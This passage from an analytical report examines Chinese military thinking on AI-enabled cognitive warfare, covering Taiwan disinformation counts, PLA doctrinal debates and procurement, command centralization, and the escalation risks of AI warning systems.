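| Items of disinformation | 2.159 million | 2.314 million | +7% |

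The number of accounts grew much faster than the number of messages. China may be spreading its posts over more accounts to avoid detection, or the bureau may have become better at finding them. Officials passed only about 3,200 items, roughly one in 700, to other government agencies for a response, presumably because most of the rest did not seem worth answering.

The bureau described the aims as deepening Taiwan's internal divisions, weakening its will to resist, discouraging its allies and winning support for Beijing's position. It said Chinese companies collected personal data on politicians and opinion leaders and used AI to make videos and deliver them to chosen audiences. During exercises in April 2025, Chinese hackers took over more than a dozen accounts on PTT, a popular Taiwanese bulletin board, and operators spread claims that China had blockaded the island's gas shipments. In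 peacetime the next tanker to dock would disprove such a claim, but it would be far more frightening during a real blockade, when it would be true.

Activity has probably kept growing. *CCP paired Taiwan drills with cyberattacks, cognitive warfare* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that the bureau counted more than 19,000 messages from 799 suspicious accounts in five days around the exercises at the turn of 2026. This figure is hard to compare with the 272 items of 2022 because a different agency counted those, probably by a different method. *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (Lee, 2026) reports that the bureau counted more than 2.5 million items in the first nine months of 2026, a rise of about 48%. That total includes "disputed" as well as false information, and the bureau serves a government whose own party is a main target of the messages.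 These counts measure effort rather than effect on the audience.

The best attempt to measure belief is a telephone survey by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies disinformation. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary, supporters of the two main opposition parties tended to agree with rumours linked to China, while supporters of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party did not. People who got their information from influencers and fan pages, which Chinese campaigns have targeted heavily, also agreed more with the rumours. The institute acknowledges that the survey does not establish causation. Opposition voters already distrust the ruling party, so they would tend to believe rumours against it whoever spread them. The institute also notes that Doublethink Lab has ties to the ruling party.

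Some analysts reply that belief is the wrong test. The institute argues that China cares less about convincing Taiwanese people of any one story than about making them distrust their government and one another. Experts quoted in *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) likewise say that disinformation can erode trust in democracy without directly changing votes. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because trust in a government falls for many reasons, including its own actions.

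### From persuasion to surrender

Online fraud is a reason not to dismiss covert persuasion altogether, because it shows that intimate, patient deception can change what a person does. Kolton and Maa argue that scams use the same methods as cognitive domain operations, and describe a woman in Taiwan who put $225,000 into a fraudulent investment after a fake online romance. But a scammer can profit from whoever happens to fall for the scam, while a propagandist who wants a country to stop resisting has to win over a large part of it, or exactly the right few people. Defenders also adapt, and Kolton and Maa report that automated detection helped Taiwan cut scam advertisements from 77,000 a week to fewer than 900.

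Surveys and scams cannot show what would happen to the will to fight. A voter who believes a rumour risks little, and a scam victim mostly loses money. A soldier who stops fighting abandons comrades and may be punished, and a citizen who favours surrender has to accept rule by the attacker. People who answer surveys or fall for scams in peacetime are not under shellfire, and their neighbours are not watching whether they hold out. Those pressures could make people more resistant, or they could lead frightened people, cut off from reliable news, to believe a rumour they would dismiss today. A small shift in opinion might decide a close election, but nobody knows how many soldiers would put down their weapons after a similar shift.

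Takagi draws evidence from the history of strategic bombing. In the 1920s the Italian theorist Giulio Douhet predicted that bombing capitals would terrify citizens into demanding peace and end wars almost at once. Takagi writes that no country surrendered because of strategic bombing in the Second World War. Japan after the atomic bombs is an arguable exception, but Germany endured years of air raids and fought on until Allied armies had overrun it. Like Zeng, Douhet expected a new technology to reach past the enemy's army and act on the will behind it. Bombing also destroyed cities, a physical effect that acting on the mind alone would not have.

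## What foreign analysts conclude and where they disagree

Analysts outside China mostly read the same articles, but they disagree about whether the PLA has adopted any of these ideas, how much of the thinking is Chinese, whether the ideas would help in a war, and whether they make war more likely.

### Doctrine or discussion?

PLA Daily has printed several rival accounts of what will decide wars in the age of AI. Wang Ronghui, who has taught at a PLA engineering academy, proposed "dissipative warfare" (耗散战) there in May 2023 and returned to it in September 2025. The Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* (2025) explains that Wang borrows the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder, from physics. In a war of attrition, the side with more people, raw materials and factories can outlast its opponent by turning them into firepower. Wang thinks AI has made those stocks less important,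 and that each side now tries to keep its own system in order while adding disorder to the enemy's, until the enemy can no longer operate as a whole.

Confused commanders add to that disorder, so the concept overlaps with cognition-centric warfare. But Wang treats minds as one of several targets, since a power cut or a blockade also creates disorder, even among people who understand what is happening.

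Three weeks after Wang's second article, the newspaper ran one by Xu Shiyong on an operation's "centre of gravity" (作战重心), the PLA's term for the most decisive problem in a given phase of fighting. Xu probably teaches at the PLA's Army Command College. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Emphases in the PLA's Operational Centers of Gravity* (2025) infers from his article that planners must now consider information first. Zhang and Meng, writing a year later, put understanding first instead.

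Jamestown nevertheless expects the PLA to adopt dissipative warfare to some degree. It argues that the leadership at least does not reject the idea, since its newspaper has printed it twice, and that Wang's account is unusually complete. Very few of the about 130 articles on AI that the newspaper's military forum had published since 2023 dealt fully with what AI means for the PLA's core concepts of war. Wang's concept also fits the standards for planning a war in the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University.

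Two articles by one author in 28 months, with no public debate in between, suggest only that the editors tolerate the idea. Jamestown itself warns, in its analysis of Xu, that a different emphasis in two articles does not necessarily mean the PLA's thinking has shifted, and the same caution should apply to Wang.

The concepts that more plausibly count as doctrine do not centre on cognition. According to CSET, PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The Pentagon describes China's "core operational concept" as multi-domain precision warfare. In this concept, AI helps to find and strike the weak points in an enemy's military systems, which benefits from good sensors and accurate missiles as well as good judgment.

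Small Wars Journal's 2025 review found Chinese writing on cognitive warfare as diffuse as Western writing on influence operations. But an army can act on an idea before anyone defines it. Congress has told the Pentagon to report on what "cognitive warfare" means, and a Senate committee has complained of persistent ambiguity (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The US Army already teaches cognitive warfare in a revised psychological operations course, which graduated its first class in 2026, according to Wasickanin, an Army public affairs officer.

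The PLA's purchase requests may therefore be better evidence than its authors' definitions. For their February 2026 study, CSET's researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They found requests that fit each version of the idea. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles, and another was for software to predict how political events would develop. A third was for an "intelligent deepfake system" with a searchable library of source material, including text in at least ten languages. A fourth was for a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse possible targets.

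Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign of experiments and prototypes, and it found no request for a major weapons system. It does not know whether the PLA adopted any of the results. The requests have since disappeared from the internet and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders cannot easily check its reading of them. Contract awards are somewhat stronger evidence because they show that the PLA chose a supplier, though not that the product works. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines award notices from the same two years. CSET counts 2,857 such notices.

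The question would come closer to being settled if exercise rules began to grade staffs on how well they understood the enemy, or if a new edition of the strategy textbook ranked cognition above information. Either change would be stronger evidence than many more newspaper articles. For now, the PLA seems to be trying out tools for both versions of cognition-centric warfare without having adopted the theory that joins them.

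### New or borrowed?

Much of the first version resembles American thinking. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to use AI, autonomous machines and closer teamwork between people and software to offset Chinese and Russian advances in precision weapons. Its main advocate was Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary. Bassler and Noon point out that the Chinese theorists' term "algorithmic warfare" resembles Work's phrasing. The theorists also expect the advantage to go to the side that better combines human creativity with machine calculation, which is close to what Work wanted.

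Decision-centric warfare, which American analysts developed around 2020, is closer still. Its proponents want to break a force into many small units that software can combine in different ways. This is meant to give the force's commander more options and make the situation harder for the enemy to understand. "Mosaic warfare" is a related idea from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

PLA authors know these concepts by name. Gertz (2026) quotes a Chinese military report on air warfare that lists "decision-centric warfare", "mosaic warfare" and "algorithmic warfare" among the new types that could soon appear in battle. The expected effect, according to the report, is to make the enemy's "cognitive environment" more and more complex until it collapses, much as the American proponents hope to do.

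The second version has older Chinese roots. Small Wars Journal connects it with the PLA's long-standing aim of "disintegrating the enemy" through political and psychological attack, and with the "Three Warfares" of public opinion, psychology and law. It also notes a similar Russian concept, "reflexive control", which means giving opponents information that leads them to make choices that favour you. American military culture, by comparison, has favoured firepower.

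Americans are now borrowing from China in turn. The Washington Times (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office was starting a cognitive warfare initiative and expected usable capabilities within three to five years. Sam Gray, the office's chief technology officer for autonomy and AI, said the United States was behind China and Iran in the technology. Gray also wanted tools to measure whether a message had resonated as expected.

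Some American writers claim that cognitive warfare is fundamentally new. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Changing Character of Engagement*, argues that older psychological operations tried to change what people think, while cognitive warfare targets how they think. The French officer François du Cluzel made much the same distinction in work for NATO, but an article in *Small Wars Journal* questions whether it is valid or useful. The distinction is hard to apply because one operation can do both. A forged report that frightens a commander changes what the commander believes, and the fear may also impair the commander's reasoning.

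Footnotes in PLA journals would help trace where each idea came from, but knowing an idea's origin does little to show whether it works; navies all over the world copied the aircraft carrier. Bassler and Noon leave open whether China is close to a military revolution or "merely stumbling along" behind American ambitions. They think both sides' efforts may end in parity, in which case they expect the United States to gain an edge from mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a goal and leaving the method to them. That practice is much harder for the PLA to copy than a concept in a report.

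### Strength or weakness?

Chinese writers hope that AI will let the PLA leap ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, called it a rare opportunity to "overtake on the curve", as a racing driver passes a rival on a bend. According to CSET, the PLA regards decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Such software could plausibly help the PLA catch up, because its commanders have never fought and so have more to gain from competent advice than veterans do.

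Bassler and Noon argue that the PLA is building a highly centralized way of making decisions, which an enemy could disable by attacking a few important systems. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, adds that centralization may stop the PLA from making good use of decision-support software. A junior officer gains little from receiving a recommendation within seconds if headquarters still has to make the decision.

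Xu's October 2025 article supports this worry. Xu writes that officers must report any change in the assessed centre of gravity at once and get approval from above. Jamestown notes that three earlier articles on the subject in the same newspaper had no such rule, and infers that the leadership distrusts frontline officers. One article is thin evidence for this, although the purges make it more believable. If the PLA applied the rule in battle, it would delay decisions just when the situation was changing.

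However, some PLA theorists argue for decentralizing, as Zhang and Meng do in proposing a spread-out command. Bassler and Noon are therefore right about the PLA's habits, but their account doesn't fit all of its theory. Much depends on whether the Party would let a brigade that had lost contact act on its own judgment, and nobody outside the PLA knows.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) focuses on information instead. Like Lim, it argues that overly optimistic reports could mislead the PLA's AI systems. It warns that Xi could then overestimate his chances against Taiwan. The institute compares this with Russia's miscalculation in Ukraine but offers no data on any Chinese system.

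Later work makes at least the claim about rosy reports more credible. Lim already cites regulations against fake training results. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports as examples of how corruption could damage the PLA in combat. It is based partly on interviews with military operators and officials who had dealt with the PLA at sea, in the air or on land, from places including the United States, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan.

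Jones and colleagues also see problems that better software would not solve. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who might disagree during a battle. The services still find it hard to fight together. They might also struggle with "dynamic targeting", finding and hitting targets that nobody planned for.

Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses because they thought other studies dwelt on strengths. They acknowledge that China has improved in almost every area and that any army, including the American one, would face serious trouble in such a war. The PLA is also trying to fix its problems with dynamic targeting. CSET found that most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA's weakness in dynamic targeting could be much smaller by 2031 than it is in 2026.

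Chinese experts have raised many of these doubts themselves. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation.

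Naval academy authors complained that some military data exists only on paper. Others wrote that exercises are a poor substitute for the missing combat data, and that the services struggle to share the data they have. Drones lose their connection when an enemy jams them, and underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some wanted common technical standards because separate systems will not work together without them. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead of China, although many Americans worry that China is ahead.

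The authors may not have known about secret progress, and censorship probably kept the harshest criticism out of print. Some of their complaints are also out of date. They described AI as unable to reason or grasp abstract concepts, which is much less true of today's models. But better models do not solve the problems of undigitized paper records, lack of war experience and radio links lost to jamming.

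How much AI helps the PLA probably depends on the task. Lim's distinction between sensor data and officers' reports suggests that AI should help most with work such as tracking ships, where its errors also become clear quickly. It should help least with judging the readiness of the PLA's own units or forecasting how Taiwan's government would react. Unscripted exercises, in which the opposing side is free to win and officers can report failure safely, would be a good test. Foreign analysts see few of the results, so they may have to judge from whether the PLA keeps promoting officers who lose in these exercises.

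### Does it make war more likely?

The hopeful argument starts from the idea that a state can win without fighting. Wang describes dissipative warfare as a form of conflict under nuclear deterrence that sheds less blood but intensifies political isolation, economic blockade and diplomatic pressure. CSET likewise writes that the PLA sees psychological warfare with AI as a decisive way to reach political goals without open conflict. The first version might also prevent wars by giving leaders a more accurate picture of their chances, since governments sometimes attack because they misjudge them.

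Both routes depend on the methods working. A blockade is already a use of force, and the other side may try to break it. Takagi's work and the evidence from Taiwan give little reason to expect persuasion alone to produce a surrender. If persuasion fails, a government that counted on an easy victory has to back down or fight. If flattering reports have corrupted the government's software, its leader may attack with more confidence than before.

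Most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's sample believed that AI and related technologies could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. They feared that software might misjudge a situation or raise a false alarm, and that people might trust it too much. Some worried about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. No war has yet tested these forecasts, but most of the experts making them still want China to build weapons that use these technologies. Rong and Hu give a similar warning about striking first.

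False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are rare. Suppose an enemy prepares a surprise attack on one day in 10,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real preparations but wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of quiet days. Over 10,000 days, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one true one, so each alarm would have about a 1% chance of being real. A government with a day to check each alarm could tolerate this, but one that expects the enemy to act within ten minutes would have to choose between ignoring a system that is right 99% of the time and attacking in response to what is probably a false alarm.

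The plans He, Xu and Liu describe for paralysing an enemy's command would add to the pressure. A government that expects to lose contact with its forces in the first minutes of a war has a reason to use them before that happens. Several of Bresnick's experts also pointed out that an army may not know whether an enemy is already inside its networks. In a crisis, it could then mistake an ordinary computer fault for the start of an attack.

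Giordano notes that operations against minds can go on continuously in peacetime and that their source is often hard to identify. Governments may therefore struggle to tell when a war has begun or what response would be proportionate. Not knowing the attacker might weaken deterrence, because a threat to retaliate has little force if the culprit can't be identified. It might also keep some disputes from escalating, since a government that is unsure who attacked it has an excuse to do nothing.

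The optimists and pessimists could both be right, because the optimists mostly have peacetime in mind and the pessimists a crisis. Propaganda and pressure may give Beijing options short of war for years, while faster command systems make a sudden confrontation more dangerous. It would be easier to judge that danger with more information about safeguards, such as whether a person must confirm an AI warning and how long that person has to do so. Bresnick suggests that China and the United States discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and standards for testing military AI, though he doubts that binding agreements are likely soon.

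American analysts also give conflicting advice on how to respond. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the United States and its allies plant false indicators in public sources so that Chinese models make bad predictions. CSET warns that the PLA may come to rely on AI that uses those same sources to interpret a crisis, and that Washington will need new ways to send credible signals. A model misled by false indicators could mistake a real threat for a bluff, or a routine exercise for the start of an invasion.
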